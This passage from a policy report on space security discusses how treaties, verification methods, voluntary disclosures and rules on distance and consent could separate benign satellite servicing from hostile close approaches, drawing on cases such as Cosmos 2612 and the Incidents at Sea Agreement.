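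The definition is also too broad if read literally. ESA is paying for ClearSpace-1 to drag PROBA-1 into the atmosphere, where most of it will burn up, so the spacecraft's purpose is to destroy an object in space. The drafters almost certainly did not mean to ban that. Their 2014 revision makes an exception for stopping the uncontrolled flight of another state's object at that state's request, but only in the definition of force. The definition of a weapon still has no such exception.

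Cosmos 2612 would probably be allowed as well. Nobody has shown that Russia built it to do damage, and under the 2014 revision a threat of force requires a clearly expressed intention to cause damage, which a silent approach does not obviously convey. Luch could also keep eavesdropping, because listening does not disrupt anything. But a satellite built to jam others from close range would be a weapon under either version.

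The United States rejected both drafts. According to WFUNA's notes for students, the main objections of the Americans and their allies are that the draft leaves out ground-based anti-satellite weapons, provides no way to check compliance and uses unclear terms. American officials also objected that a state could develop and store space weapons on the ground, then launch them soon after leaving the treaty.

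Russia and China replied in a joint paper in 2015 that the ban on force would already forbid a party to fire a ground-based missile at another party's satellite. They considered verification in orbit too difficult for the time being and proposed leaving it to a later protocol, which the 2014 draft allows for. Supporters of the draft can also point out that the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no inspection system to verify that ban.

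The reply about missiles is correct but does not remove the American concern. A ban on use would leave the missiles in place and would not stop a state from testing them on its own satellites, as China did in 2007 and Russia in 2021. The Outer Space Treaty is only a partial precedent, because a robotic arm, unlike a nuclear warhead, has innocent uses in orbit. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which has strained trust in the treaty's ban.

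Self-interest on both sides helps explain the deadlock. WFUNA describes the United States as stronger in orbit and Russia and China as more reliant on ground-based weapons, so each side wants limits where the other has the advantage. That doesn't make the American objections wrong or the Russian and Chinese proposal insincere.

### Could anyone check a ban?

Even a precise definition would need some means of catching violations. UNIDIR describes tracking, exchanges of data, satellite images of the ground, on-site inspection and open-source information as tools that states would have to combine, because none is sufficient by itself. For a servicing satellite, each of the main options would leave something important out:

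| Method | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection before launch | A projectile, an explosive charge or an undeclared small satellite on board | Later orders and software updates; the intended use of a permitted arm |
| Inspection satellites | External equipment, damage, released objects | Equipment under the outer panels; the operator's orders |
| Shared tracking | Plane changes, close approaches, time spent near a target | Eavesdropping, most jamming, the reason for a visit |
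| Declarations by the owner | The stated purpose and expected manoeuvres | Anything the owner conceals or leaves out |

Inspection before launch would reveal the most, and UNIDIR calls on-site activities the most intrusive part of any verification system. Such activities require agreed access, trained inspectors and protection for company secrets. Inspectors would also have to watch or seal the satellite until lift-off to ensure that it was not swapped for another. Inspectors might well have found the object that Cosmos 2543 later released at high speed, but on MEV-1 they would have found a docking probe that Intelsat had already described publicly.

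In the 1980s, Canada's foreign ministry had Spar Aerospace, which built the space shuttle's robotic arm, study a system called PAXSAT. One version would have sent satellites to examine other spacecraft in orbit with cameras and other sensors. The engineers reasoned that a spacecraft's outward form, including its antennas, openings and power supply, shows what it does. They judged the scheme feasible with the technology of the day, but Canada never built it.

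That reasoning works for a large laser weapon, which needs conspicuous optics and a great deal of power, but not for a servicer, whose arm looks the same whatever its owner intends. Inspection satellites would also have limited reach in low orbit. At 400 km, one with 1,000 m/s of delta-v could turn its orbital plane by only about seven degrees, unless it had months to wait for natural drift. In GEO, where most satellites share one plane, a few inspection satellites could cover the whole belt.

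A PAXSAT satellite would itself be a dual-purpose spacecraft that makes close approaches. States would consent to its inspections in advance through the treaty, and an international body could publish what it found. GSSAP and Cosmos 2612 use the same technology without those arrangements. In defending Cosmos 2612, Yuri Knutov described the kind of inspection PAXSAT would carry out, except that Russia would choose the target and keep the results.

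Shared tracking is the least intrusive option, and governments are already discussing it. An expert group of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) has to work out which tracking information states should exchange, how they should exchange it, and who should host it. The group's chair circulated the *Chair's updated draft recommendations* (COPUOS, 2026) in June. A common catalogue would let countries without their own radars check a powerful state's account. But UNIDIR warns that small satellites are hard to follow, that coverage has gaps, and that users would need protection against false data. States could also keep withholding the orbits of their most secret satellites.

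In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the difficulty of controlling a technology through arms agreements depends on how easily an observer can distinguish its civilian and military uses, and how deeply it is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. They note that nearly all technology has both kinds of use, so dual use alone cannot explain why some technologies are harder to control.

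Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreement is hardest when a weapon looks like its civilian counterpart and the technology is also widely integrated. The resemblance means that other states can detect cheating only through intrusive inspections. Wide integration means that those inspections would also expose other information, such as the design of other military systems, which gives the inspected state reason to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe compared modern armament technologies on both measures and found that the record of agreements fitted the theory well.

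Servicing satellites meet the first condition almost perfectly. They increasingly meet the second, because a military inspection satellite can use the same sensors, engines and software as a debris remover, and armed forces are adding fuelling ports to their own satellites. An arms control inspector who learned how well a servicer navigates would also learn something about the builder's military satellites.

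UNIDIR notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by intent and still provides for inspections, even though industry everywhere uses chemicals that could go into weapons. A definition based on purpose therefore need not make a treaty unworkable. But inspectors can return to a chemical factory year after year, while nobody can re-inspect a satellite's interior after launch. Even under the convention, no state has ever used the procedure for challenge inspections.

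### From weapons to conduct

A rule about conduct largely avoids this trade-off, since outsiders can track a satellite's manoeuvres without inspecting its interior. The idea gained support after an earlier group of government experts failed to agree on a report in 2019. Wilton Park's *Past and future discussions on PAROS* (2025), a conference summary, attributes this failure to disputes over verification, definitions and whether measures should be legally binding.

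In December 2020 the General Assembly adopted a British resolution that asked governments which actions in space they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening. A second resolution set up a working group to develop norms of behaviour. According to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*, 163 states supported it in committee, eight opposed it and nine abstained. Russia and China voted against it, and Russia objected that the United Nations should concentrate on preventing an arms race rather than on space security in a broad sense.

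The group met from 2022 to 2023 and ended without an agreed report, mainly because Russia objected. *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* (West, 2024), a recap for the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, describes a final session that moved into private talks and still ended in deadlock. The chair published his own summary, and later proposals on notice of close approaches draw on it.

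Rules on conduct have had their main success with missile tests. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Dozens of countries have made the same promise, and in December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make it, by 155 votes to nine. Russia and China voted against that resolution too.

A test ban suits this approach well because anyone with a decent radar can see a satellite break into thousands of pieces, without needing to know what the missile's designers intended. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), an event report by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), describes a paper that Canada presented in July 2026 on turning the promise into a treaty. Canada's representative compared the proposal with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests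 in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Governments had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but mistrust and verification problems stopped them, so they banned the ones they could detect.

The report also credits the promises with helping to prevent further tests since 2021. They may have helped, but the evidence is weak, because nobody destroyed a satellite with a missile between the American interception of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019 either, when no such promise existed. The moratorium also does not cover close approaches. Even if Cosmos 2612 had rammed X36 and filled its orbit with debris, the collision would not have violated a promise about missiles launched from the ground.

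The 2024 experts' report brought the two approaches together. According to UNIDIR's *Space security next steps* (2024), no earlier report on PAROS had won consensus, although the idea dates from 1978. American, Russian and Chinese experts all accepted this one. Their agreement was limited, because they listed elements that a future treaty might contain without seeking a common view on every element.

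Several items on the list concern close approaches. States might have to ensure, as far as feasible, that their satellites do not operate near another state's without "appropriate notification", and to keep a safe separation, though the report gives no figure. They might also have to refrain from physically connecting to another state's object without "appropriate consultation and/or consent". That last phrase leaves a large disagreement unresolved, because if consultation is enough, a state could ask permission to dock, be refused and dock anyway.

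The experts' report suggests that verifying dual-use systems might involve monitoring their actual use instead of only assessing their characteristics, which comes close to accepting that design is the wrong thing to inspect. This agrees with RAND's advice to judge behaviour and effects, and like that advice, it is little help before an attack. The experts acknowledged that terms such as "proximity" and "safe separation" would be difficult to define and check.

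### Why governments still disagree

Diplomats often describe the dispute as one between a binding treaty and voluntary norms, but two separate questions are involved. One is whether a measure should bind states legally. The other is whether it should limit weapons or conduct. Proposals exist for all four combinations:

| | Limits on weapons | Rules on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Pledges not to be the first to place weapons in space | The moratorium on destructive missile tests |
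| Legally binding | The Russian and Chinese draft treaty | A treaty banning destructive missile tests |

Governments that want binding limits on weapons have a reasonable case. A government can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it chooses, and a rule on conduct still lets states build and deploy the weapons that make close approaches alarming. The countries with the best sensors and the most satellites would also have the most influence over what counts as responsible behavior. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had stationed them there, and supporters of a new treaty want to act equally early on other weapons. Pledges not to be the first to place weapons in space, which the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 79/21* stresses, are meant as a step toward that goal.

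Supporters of rules on conduct answer that a treaty nobody can verify would constrain only honest states. Rules on conduct can cover lasers, jamming and missiles on the ground as well as objects in orbit, and they don't require agreement on what a weapon is. They can also start as voluntary commitments and become law later. For servicing satellites, these rules are more feasible than limits on weapons, because tracking can detect a close approach far more reliably than an inspection can establish intent. But they give little protection against a state that obeys them until it attacks, and limits on purpose-built weapons would at least make such an attack harder to prepare.

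Many governments see no need to choose between voluntary measures and a binding treaty. In the *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Outer Space*, from its Permanent Mission in Geneva, Pakistan calls for a focus on both capabilities and behaviours while still pressing for a treaty. Some of the 2024 experts held that voluntary and binding measures could advance together. Others accepted voluntary measures only as a complement to a treaty, not a substitute.

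### The working group in 2026

By the end of 2023 the General Assembly had created two new working groups, one mainly for each camp. It then merged them into a single group on PAROS "in all its aspects", which is to hold eight one-week sessions in Geneva from 2025 to 2028, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*.

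The merger put both sides of the dispute in the same group but did not settle it. At an organisational meeting in February 2025, states could not agree on how to divide the time between voluntary and binding measures, according to Project Ploughshares' *A Short Guide to the OEWG on PAROS in All Its Aspects*. The first full session, in April, was supposed to move past this disagreement, but West (2025) reports in *Open in Name Only* that the group struggled through the session.

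The third session, from 6 to 10 July 2026, dealt with close approaches directly, three months before Cosmos 2612 reached X36. The two camps were still easy to recognise from their side events, which both began at 13:15 on 9 July. The United Nations' *No First Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) lists Russia's event on pledges not to place weapons in space first, and its *Rendez-vous and Proximity Operations* (2026) lists Britain's on close approaches.

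States also had more text to negotiate over than before. Pakistan proposed wording for a possible treaty and for voluntary norms, including language on uncoordinated approaches. The Philippines reaffirmed the UN Charter's ban on force and the duty of due regard, according to its space agency (PhilSA, 2026).

The most detailed wording on approaches came from a researcher at the Vienna centre. Reitmann (2026), in *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, proposes that states should:

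- agree any docking or capture with the target's owner, operator or other responsible party
- publish the timing and trajectories of close approaches that form part of military tests and exercises
- equip spacecraft designed for close approaches with effective collision avoidance systems and keep them on paths that avoid safety risks
- announce in advance when a satellite will release a smaller one.

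These rules would have required notice of the small satellite that Cosmos 2542 released in 2019. They would have constrained Cosmos 2612 much less. It apparently never touched X36, so the consent rule would not have applied. Russia would have had to publish its plans only if the visit counted as a test or exercise, and it could have called the visit an operation. Reitmann proposes no minimum distance, so only the general duties of safety and due regard would have governed how close Cosmos 2612 came.

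The Vienna centre has also suggested operational standards that define when an unauthorised approach is a threat, as well as better registration and crisis communication. VCDNP's *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026) argues that states could adopt such steps separately and later write them into a treaty. A shared definition would be valuable, but it would have to settle cases like the plane match that divided analysts in May 2026.

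Support for rules of this kind is broad, though difficult to measure. *The Space Norms Atlas* (Reitmann, 2026) finds about 150 proposed norms in statements and papers from United Nations talks since 2012, and concludes that norms are emerging whether or not all states like the approach. Britain, which has led the campaign for rules on conduct, paid for the study. Governments keep proposing rules, but the count is not evidence that Russia, China or the United States would stop inspecting satellites without consent.

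Cosmos 2612's visit does not appear to have sped up the negotiations. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense report, says delegations left Geneva after the group's second year having arguably achieved very little. Jessica West, who has followed the talks for years, said the rival powers seemed to be living in two different worlds. The group has until mid-2028 to produce its recommendations. Any it agrees on will not bind anyone until states turn them into a treaty or into their own national law.

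## What could be disclosed so that a benign approach is recognised?

An operator can help others recognise its servicer as harmless without waiting for a treaty. It can announce what the spacecraft will do, show that the client agreed, and help outsiders follow the flight. Diplomats call such voluntary steps transparency and confidence-building measures (TCBMs). But an attacker can make announcements too. Lindbergh, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Global Norms of Behavior and Legal Regimes*, warn that hostile actors could "disguise" an operation by calling it servicing.

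### When a statement is worth believing

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem. A government that threatens war may be bluffing, and a bluffer has every reason to sound sincere. Fearon argued that a threat is credible only if a bluffer would hesitate to make it. A government can make its threat credible by sinking costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not war follows. It can also tie its hands by making a public commitment that would embarrass it if it backed down.

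Fearon wrote about threats, but the same logic applies to reassurance. If honest and hostile operators would gain equally from being trusted, a disclosure separates them when

cost to an honest operator < benefit of being trusted < cost to a hostile operator

A published flight plan is better evidence of a benign approach than a press release, which an honest servicer or an attacker could issue with almost no effort. An honest servicer was going to fly the published path anyway, while an attacker must either follow it and give up the attack or deviate from it in view of others.

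Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10 prolonged approaches is hostile and that 95 per cent of harmless operators publish a notice. If 80 per cent of hostile operators also publish one, a notice lowers the chance of hostility only from 10 to about 9 per cent. If the notice is so demanding that only 10 per cent of hostile operators publish one, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, and an approach without notice has a 67 per cent chance of being hostile. But if only half of harmless operators publish notices, an approach without one has only a 17 per cent chance of being hostile. Silence is therefore suspicious only where operators normally publish notices, which is why Russia's silence about Cosmos 2612 was weak evidence by itself.

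### Notice, registration and consent

Before an approach, the servicing operator could publish the target, the dates, the closest planned distance and the path the spacecraft will take if it aborts. Neighbouring operators would then know why a new object has arrived, and trackers could compare its flight with the plan. An attacker who published a false plan would risk exposure as soon as the spacecraft left the stated path.

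A true notice can also hide a second purpose, since a spacecraft could visit its declared client exactly as announced while recording a neighbour's signals throughout. Publishing a notice would still put an attacker at a disadvantage, because it identifies the operator before the visit. Armed forces would resist giving notice the most, because a target's operator who knows an inspector is coming can make the satellite stop transmitting, turn away or move.

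When registering a satellite, states could give a more precise purpose than "serving the defence ministry" and later report major changes of orbit. Reitmann proposes that they also register any smaller satellites on board that will later fly separately. States could easily keep the stated purpose vague, since "technology test" is true of almost any new military satellite, but an undeclared satellite is harder to hide because trackers will usually see a second object appear. States with secret payloads would therefore object to Reitmann's proposal.

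The satellite owner's consent is the hardest disclosure to fake, because the owner can deny it. A servicing company could publish a short statement from the owner that leaves out the price and technical terms. Some owners would dislike even that, because it would reveal to customers and competitors that a satellite is failing or low on propellant. The owner's consent also does little to reassure operators of nearby satellites, since a state could send a servicer to its own satellite to get close to a foreign one.

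*Maneuvering Towards Safe and Responsible Rendezvous and Proximity Operations in Space* (Jenkins, 2024) treats two-way communication between the spacecraft as a sign of consent. This could work for a working client satellite with a compatible radio, although an intruder with stolen command codes might also make it reply. Debris such as a dead rocket stage cannot reply, so the owner has to consent on its behalf, preferably with confirmation from the state that registered it.

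### Orbit data, images and outside tracking

Operators usually know their satellites' positions far more precisely than the public catalogue shows. According to AIAA, the American society of aerospace engineers, the industry guide *Satellite Orbital Safety Best Practices 3.0* stresses sharing precise predicted orbits with estimates of their error, which the catalogue's two-line elements (TLEs) lack. A servicing company could publish such data throughout an approach. Independent radars would expose data falsified by several kilometres, but they would probably not detect a false figure of 100 m in place of 50 m. Military operators have a reason to refuse, since an enemy could use a published prediction to target the satellite.

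Images can show details that tracking cannot, such as the servicer's arm or damage to the target. They are easy to fabricate or release selectively, but outsiders can at least check whether the shadows and the Earth in the background fit the stated time and orbit. Astroscale could easily publish close-ups from ADRAS-J because they showed an empty rocket stage, but the owner of a working satellite may not want its antennas seen publicly.

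All these checks need tracking data that both sides trust. Data from one government, or from companies that depend on its contracts, may not convince a rival. If networks in several countries agree, a shared error or a coordinated lie is less likely. When SJ-21 and SJ-25 met in 2025, American and Swiss firms published their own observations, but a Chinese or Indian network could have added confirmation from outside the West. Satellite owners can still mislead a network by manoeuvring during gaps in its coverage. Governments with secret satellites would resist a better network because it would find those satellites too, and companies that sell tracking data would not want to give it away.

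Alver and colleagues rank better public tracking as their top recommendation. Lindbergh and colleagues hope such tracking will eventually let operators verify intent. That is probably too optimistic, since a spacecraft can keep to its plan and still eavesdrop.

*Japan's Guidelines on a License to Operate a Spacecraft Performing On-Orbit Servicing* (Cabinet Office, 2021) require that a servicer's paint and insulation not prevent observers on the ground from tracking it. This rule comes close to a costly signal in Fearon's sense, because staying visible barely hinders an honest servicer but would remove the main advantage of a spacecraft built for covert approaches.

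### Contact points and automatic functions

Intelsat could not get an explanation from Luch's operators in 2015. Under Reitmann's proposals, civil, commercial and military operators would all publish contact details, for example through the United Nations Satellite Operator Contact Hub, and promptly acknowledge and answer messages. Many contact lists do not include a duty to reply, and contact details are of little use without one.

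An operator may lie when asked about an approach, but a specific answer is still useful because others can test it. If the operator says its servicer has aborted and will be 20 km away by tomorrow, trackers will know by then whether that was true. Armed forces may refuse to answer because even a brief reply can confirm whose satellite it is.

Disclosing automatic functions would help observers interpret failures like those of DART and Orbital Express, which they could have mistaken for deliberate moves. The operator would list the steps the computer can take alone, the decisions reserved for people, and the kinds of fault that trigger an abort. An observer who then saw the servicer suddenly back away would have a likely explanation.

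This is the hardest disclosure to verify. Outsiders cannot see the software, and the operator can change it after launch. *Space systems* (ISO 24330, 2022), the international standard for servicing, treats the ability to update or patch software in flight as key to a resilient design. An attacker could also publish a list of faults in advance and later blame one of them for a hostile approach. Companies would resist because guidance software is among their most valuable secrets. Publishing the exact threshold for an abort could also let a rival trigger one, perhaps by shining a laser into the camera.

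An operator can reduce these problems by naming the kinds of event that trigger an abort, such as lost navigation or a wrong attitude, without giving the numerical thresholds. It can also publish the path the spacecraft will follow after an abort, so that if one happens, others can check whether the spacecraft follows that path. A neural network like the world model that Eddy and colleagues trained may have no readable list of triggers. The operator could then describe only the fixed limits that override the network.

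### What states agreed in 2013

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013) is the main international list of measures for making space activities more transparent. Experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted it by consensus under a Russian chair. Every measure is voluntary. The experts recommend that states share basic orbital data, open their registries of space objects to the public and set up contact points for coordination. They also encourage visits to launch sites and tracking centres, and consultations to clarify "ambiguous situations".

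The experts ask states to notify others of manoeuvres that may endanger their satellites. This leaves a large gap, because a state could decide that a careful approach on a passively safe path posed no danger, say nothing, and still claim to follow the recommendation.

The experts also require that any new measure has been shown to work, that other parties can confirm a state applies it, and that it reduces the causes of mistrust. Other parties can easily confirm the dates and distances a state gives notice of, but they would struggle to confirm the abort triggers it discloses.

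States have followed the report unevenly. In 2013, the experts could already point to launch notices, shared tracking data and published space policies. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, reports that in 2023 the Disarmament Commission adopted recommendations by consensus on putting the measures into practice. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, contrasts this with the working group on norms of behaviour, which failed to agree that year. Russia and China apparently find voluntary transparency easier to accept than rules on responsible conduct, at least on paper.

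According to Wilton Park's *Transparency and confidence building measures* (2025), a summary of a January 2025 meeting, no dedicated platform exists for carrying out transparency and confidence-building measures. Participants repeatedly praised the Hague Code of Conduct, under which states give notice of missile and rocket launches and file a yearly declaration, but there is no equivalent for close approaches. In *Statement to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, Peter Martinez (2026) still listed prior notice of close approaches and timely registration of military satellites among possible future measures. Martinez was a member of the 2013 group, so his list suggests that little has changed on these two points.

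Disclosing more can alarm a rival instead of reassuring it. Participants at Wilton Park warned that a state that publishes its military space doctrine to be open may appear threatening as a result. The British-American operation of September 2025 shows that a public announcement can serve as a warning.

### What the servicing industry has written down

The Consortium for Execution of Rendezvous and Servicing Operations (CONFERS) began with DARPA funding. It is now an independent trade association that brings together companies, government organisations and research institutes, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *CONFERS Re-elects iBOSS Chairman, Joerg Kreisel, as President* (2026). It publishes guiding principles and, separately, recommended design and operational practices. An ESA study lists the October 2022 revisions of both, the latest known, among its reference documents.

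In comments to the US Office of Space Commerce, CONFERS (2023) explained that under its principles, operators should tell the relevant states about the general nature, conduct, locations and results of servicing. This falls short of public notice, because a company could comply by informing governments privately. Weeden noted in a briefing for the United Nations that CONFERS has also written a breakdown of mission phases and a lexicon. Shared definitions matter because a notice is of little use if its readers disagree about when "proximity operations" begin.

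CONFERS wrote the first drafts of ISO 24330, with a team from 26 companies. ISO still lists the first edition, from July 2022, as the published version. Several of its clauses concern disclosure:

- The servicer and client should work openly, and the standard presupposes that they notify the proper state authorities of the nature, timing and location of the operation.
- They must take reasonable measures to communicate with nearby operators who have safety concerns about the servicer's intentions.
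- They must have a procedure for telling the public promptly about faults that could affect others.
- They should share lessons from successes and failures while protecting trade secrets.

The standard also requires operators to be trained to notice faults and intervene by hand, but its clauses on software and training do not require the company to publish the computer's decisions.

Military operators are mostly outside these arrangements. The CONFERS principles are for commercial operations, as their title states. The scope of ISO 24330 covers "all participants" in the servicing industry and neither names nor excludes armed forces. But the standard defines a servicer as an organisation that works under contract and a client as the one that contracts for the service. A military inspection satellite that arrives uninvited has no client, although its flight would fit the standard's definition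 of proximity operations. As with other ISO standards, compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Reitmann would have states apply the standard to docking and capture by any spacecraft they control, including military ones.

Japan has gone furthest in turning such practices into licence conditions. A servicing company must have a contract with, or consent from, a client with the authority to give it. The company must also release the main features of the mission and share its orbit and planned manoeuvres with official tracking organisations. However, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, the guidelines do not apply to satellites that the state operates directly or through contractors it supervises. A military servicer could therefore do the same job without making the same disclosures.

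### A notice for a debris removal mission

The public notice for ADRAS-J is an existing model for such disclosure, though a short one. *Information and Applying for a Permission Related to the Launching of Spacecraft*, published by Japan's Cabinet Office, names the spacecraft and the company, and gives the dates of the sequence from rendezvous to separation as 18 February to late November 2024. It also lists an additional mission from 7 to 14 July 2025 and links to a more detailed document. The page was last updated on 8 July, a day after the additional mission began, so it does not show how much warning other operators received.

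The notice below, published on 1 February, is for an invented mission in which a company will remove a dead 3-tonne rocket stage from an orbit at 600 km.

| Item | Minimum entry | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Catalogue number, company, licensing state | The object's track since launch; the licence, if the state confirms it |
| Target and consent | Catalogue number of the stage; statement from its owner | The consent, by asking the owner |
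| Dates | Approach from 1 March; within 10 km from 20 March; capture between 1 and 30 April | The approach dates, to within about a day |
| Closest distance | 1 km until 25 March, then 100 m, then contact | Roughly the 1 km limit; the 100 m limit only with better sensors |
| Other satellites | Never within 50 km of another working satellite for more than three hours | Compliance, wherever the other orbit is known |
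| Abort | Retreat to at least 20 km within a day; no new attempt for three days | The retreat and the wait, but not the cause |
| Automatic functions | Computer flies between holding points and can abort for lost navigation, wrong attitude or lost contact; people approve each advance and the capture | Almost nothing directly |
| Disposal | Joined pair descends to 350 km within 90 days | The descent |
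| Contact | Telephone number staffed day and night | Whether someone answers |

The promise about other satellites matters most to governments that have no interest in the rocket stage. A state that keeps a satellite's orbit secret could check compliance privately. But the promise would give little warning of an attack, because a spacecraft approaching as fast as Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36 would go from 50 km away to 5 km away in about three hours.

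Declaring the target can give much earlier warning. If the servicer changed its orbital plane to match another satellite's, as Cosmos 2612 did in May, trackers could see within days that it was no longer heading for the stage. The company would then have to explain the change, and an explanation is easier to demand when there is a published plan to compare with the track.

Of everything in the notice, the descent comes closest to an irreversible commitment, because it uses propellant the servicer cannot recover. Lowering the servicer and the captured object from 600 to 350 km takes about 140 m/s of delta-v. If the two weigh 3.5 tonnes together, the servicer burns roughly 160 to 220 kg of ordinary chemical propellant. An honest remover needs this propellant anyway, but an impostor would have to carry it and could not use it to reach another target. However, observers see the descent only after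 the capture, and a patient attacker might complete one honest removal to earn trust.

### Would disclosure give too much away?

Most of the notice above would reveal little sensitive information, although companies and armed forces object that disclosure exposes commercial secrets and military capabilities. Dates, distances and the disposal orbit describe where the spacecraft goes, which a rival with good radars would learn anyway. They do not reveal how sharp the cameras are, how the arm grips or how the software navigates. Outsiders can check whether a servicer retreated to 20 km without knowing anything about the sensor that triggered the retreat.

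Servicing companies could also benefit from disclosure. Simpson and Johnson, in *Transparency and Security Assurances for Commercial NewSpace On-Orbit Servicing*, argue that geopolitics must be a major part of any judgement about whether servicing is commercially viable, and note that satellites have no defences against physical attack. A company whose spacecraft alarm foreign governments could find it harder to get licences, insurance and customers.

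The objection is much stronger for military inspection, where the visit is often secret. An operator that announces the target loses the chance to catch it unprepared. Near-universal notice for servicing would therefore help observers separate servicers from inspectors, but would not show which inspectors were sent only to observe. Armed forces could still disclose some information. The US Air Force announced GSSAP before its first launch without publishing a list of targets, and it could release the dates and distances of past visits once surprise no longer mattered.

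Military servicing is easier to disclose than inspection, because a defence ministry refuelling its own satellite does not need surprise. It could announce the dates and promise to keep the servicer a stated distance from foreign satellites, without revealing what its own satellite does or how much propellant it received. Other countries could check the distance with their own sensors.

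## Would rules on distance and consent help?

Disclosure works for an operator that wants others to see its spacecraft as harmless, but it does little about one that prefers to arrive unannounced, as most operators of military inspection satellites do. Rules on distance and consent would cover both. They would set how close a spacecraft may come to someone else's satellite, or whose permission its operator needs, and the satellite's owner could then object to a specific violation.

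### Four proposals

In *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit*, Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, with Kaitlyn Johnson and Thomas Roberts, compared the options for GEO: better tracking, shared records of how satellites normally behave, bodyguard satellites, and keep-out zones, which are declared volumes that an owner asks or requires others not to enter. They found no option that was both easy to introduce and clearly worth its drawbacks. Their plan would forbid nothing at first. It would begin with an internationally agreed definition of a consented approach and make progress on safety before tackling security.

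Records of normal behaviour are hard to use because researchers in this field often call a satellite's behaviour normal if it matches that satellite's own past. By that test, it is normal for Luch to move in beside another operator's satellite. Yet Luch had occupied more than 20 positions in GEO by 2022, and Johnson and colleagues found no other satellite in the American catalogue that behaved like it. A useful norm would have to compare Luch with other satellites.

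Weeden argued in an earlier essay for The Space Review that rules are worth having even if states sometimes break them. Agreed rules help outsiders tell a hostile approach from a peaceful one and make a victim's response look more legitimate.

Jenkins, who teaches space policy at George Washington University, wants close operations to become ordinary. He expects states to carry them out with or without agreed rules, and he thinks the United States should lead by doing them safely and openly, so that deviations stand out. He treats consent as a useful standard for a responsible approach. That would be awkward for his own country, because he cites the American GSSAP inspection satellites as an example of operating without consent. He also hopes an international body could one day use close approaches to check whether states keep other agreements.

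Benjamin Staats, a US Army space operations officer, would regulate how operators behave and how they register their spacecraft, because the same hardware can serve many purposes. He doubts that better tracking alone could verify compliance, so he would also bring partner countries into the tracking network, declassify more data and improve the channels through which states clear up ambiguous cases. He wants to back the rules with a credible threat of retaliation against anyone who undermines them.

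Brian Chow, an independent policy analyst, goes furthest. In *Stalkers in Space*, Chow (2017) proposes that a state be allowed to shadow only a few of another country's satellites at once. A state that exceeded this limit would count as the aggressor, and the other country could disable the shadowing spacecraft as a last resort before any attack. Chow worries about a surprise attack on many critical satellites at once, and he sees no peaceful reason to shadow so many together.

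The limit was two, three, four or some other number in Defense News' *Fund Pre-emptive Self-Defense in Space* (2015), and between three and five by 2017. Chow would leave the choice first to the Pentagon and then to international negotiation. For GEO, he defines "close" as within 0.2 degrees (about 148 km along the belt) of the other satellite in longitude or inclination. Taken literally, the "or" would make most working GEO satellites close to one another, because nearly all have inclinations near zero. He presumably means that both conditions must be met, since he says that neither the United States nor China would have to move a satellite to comply.

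Chow (2018), in *Space Arms Control*, proposed a treaty based on the idea. Servicing and debris removal spacecraft would broadcast their positions continuously, and their owners would announce each move well in advance. States could add inspections before launch and a ban on testing several close operations at once. Chow (2020) made self-defence zones and bodyguard spacecraft the two core measures of a plan for managing space traffic. Chow and the political scientist Albert Wohlstetter had first proposed the zones in 1985. In a commentary for SpaceNews, Chow describes zones whose owners could inspect and expel any intruder. This rule would be much stricter than a limit on the number of nearby spacecraft, because it would apply even to a single visitor.

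| Proposal | What it would permit | What it would forbid | How states would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree definitions first | Any approach, until states agree on norms | Nothing at first | Better tracking; records of normal behaviour |
| Make consent the norm | Approaches that both sides know about and accept | One-sided approaches, by custom and not by law | Two-way communication |
| Regulate conduct and registration | Approaches that follow agreed rules | Conduct or registration that breaks them | Partners' sensors, declassified data, direct contact |
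| Limit shadowing | Staying close to a few of a country's satellites | Staying close to more than the limit | Tracking, position broadcasts, announced moves, inspection before launch |

### The model from the sea

Samson suggests that military satellite operators hold talks like those that led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing each other, cutting across each other's bows and practising attack runs. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972 to prevent such encounters.

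The agreement requires ships to stay well clear of each other to avoid the risk of collision. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance and must not embarrass or endanger it. Neither side may simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other's ships. Nor may it launch objects towards those ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each side warns mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on reports of incidents, and officers from both navies meet every year to review them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

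The agreement sets no minimum distance. The two governments promised to study fixed distances afterwards but never agreed on any. The agreement also does not restrict surveillance, which is probably one reason both navies could accept it.

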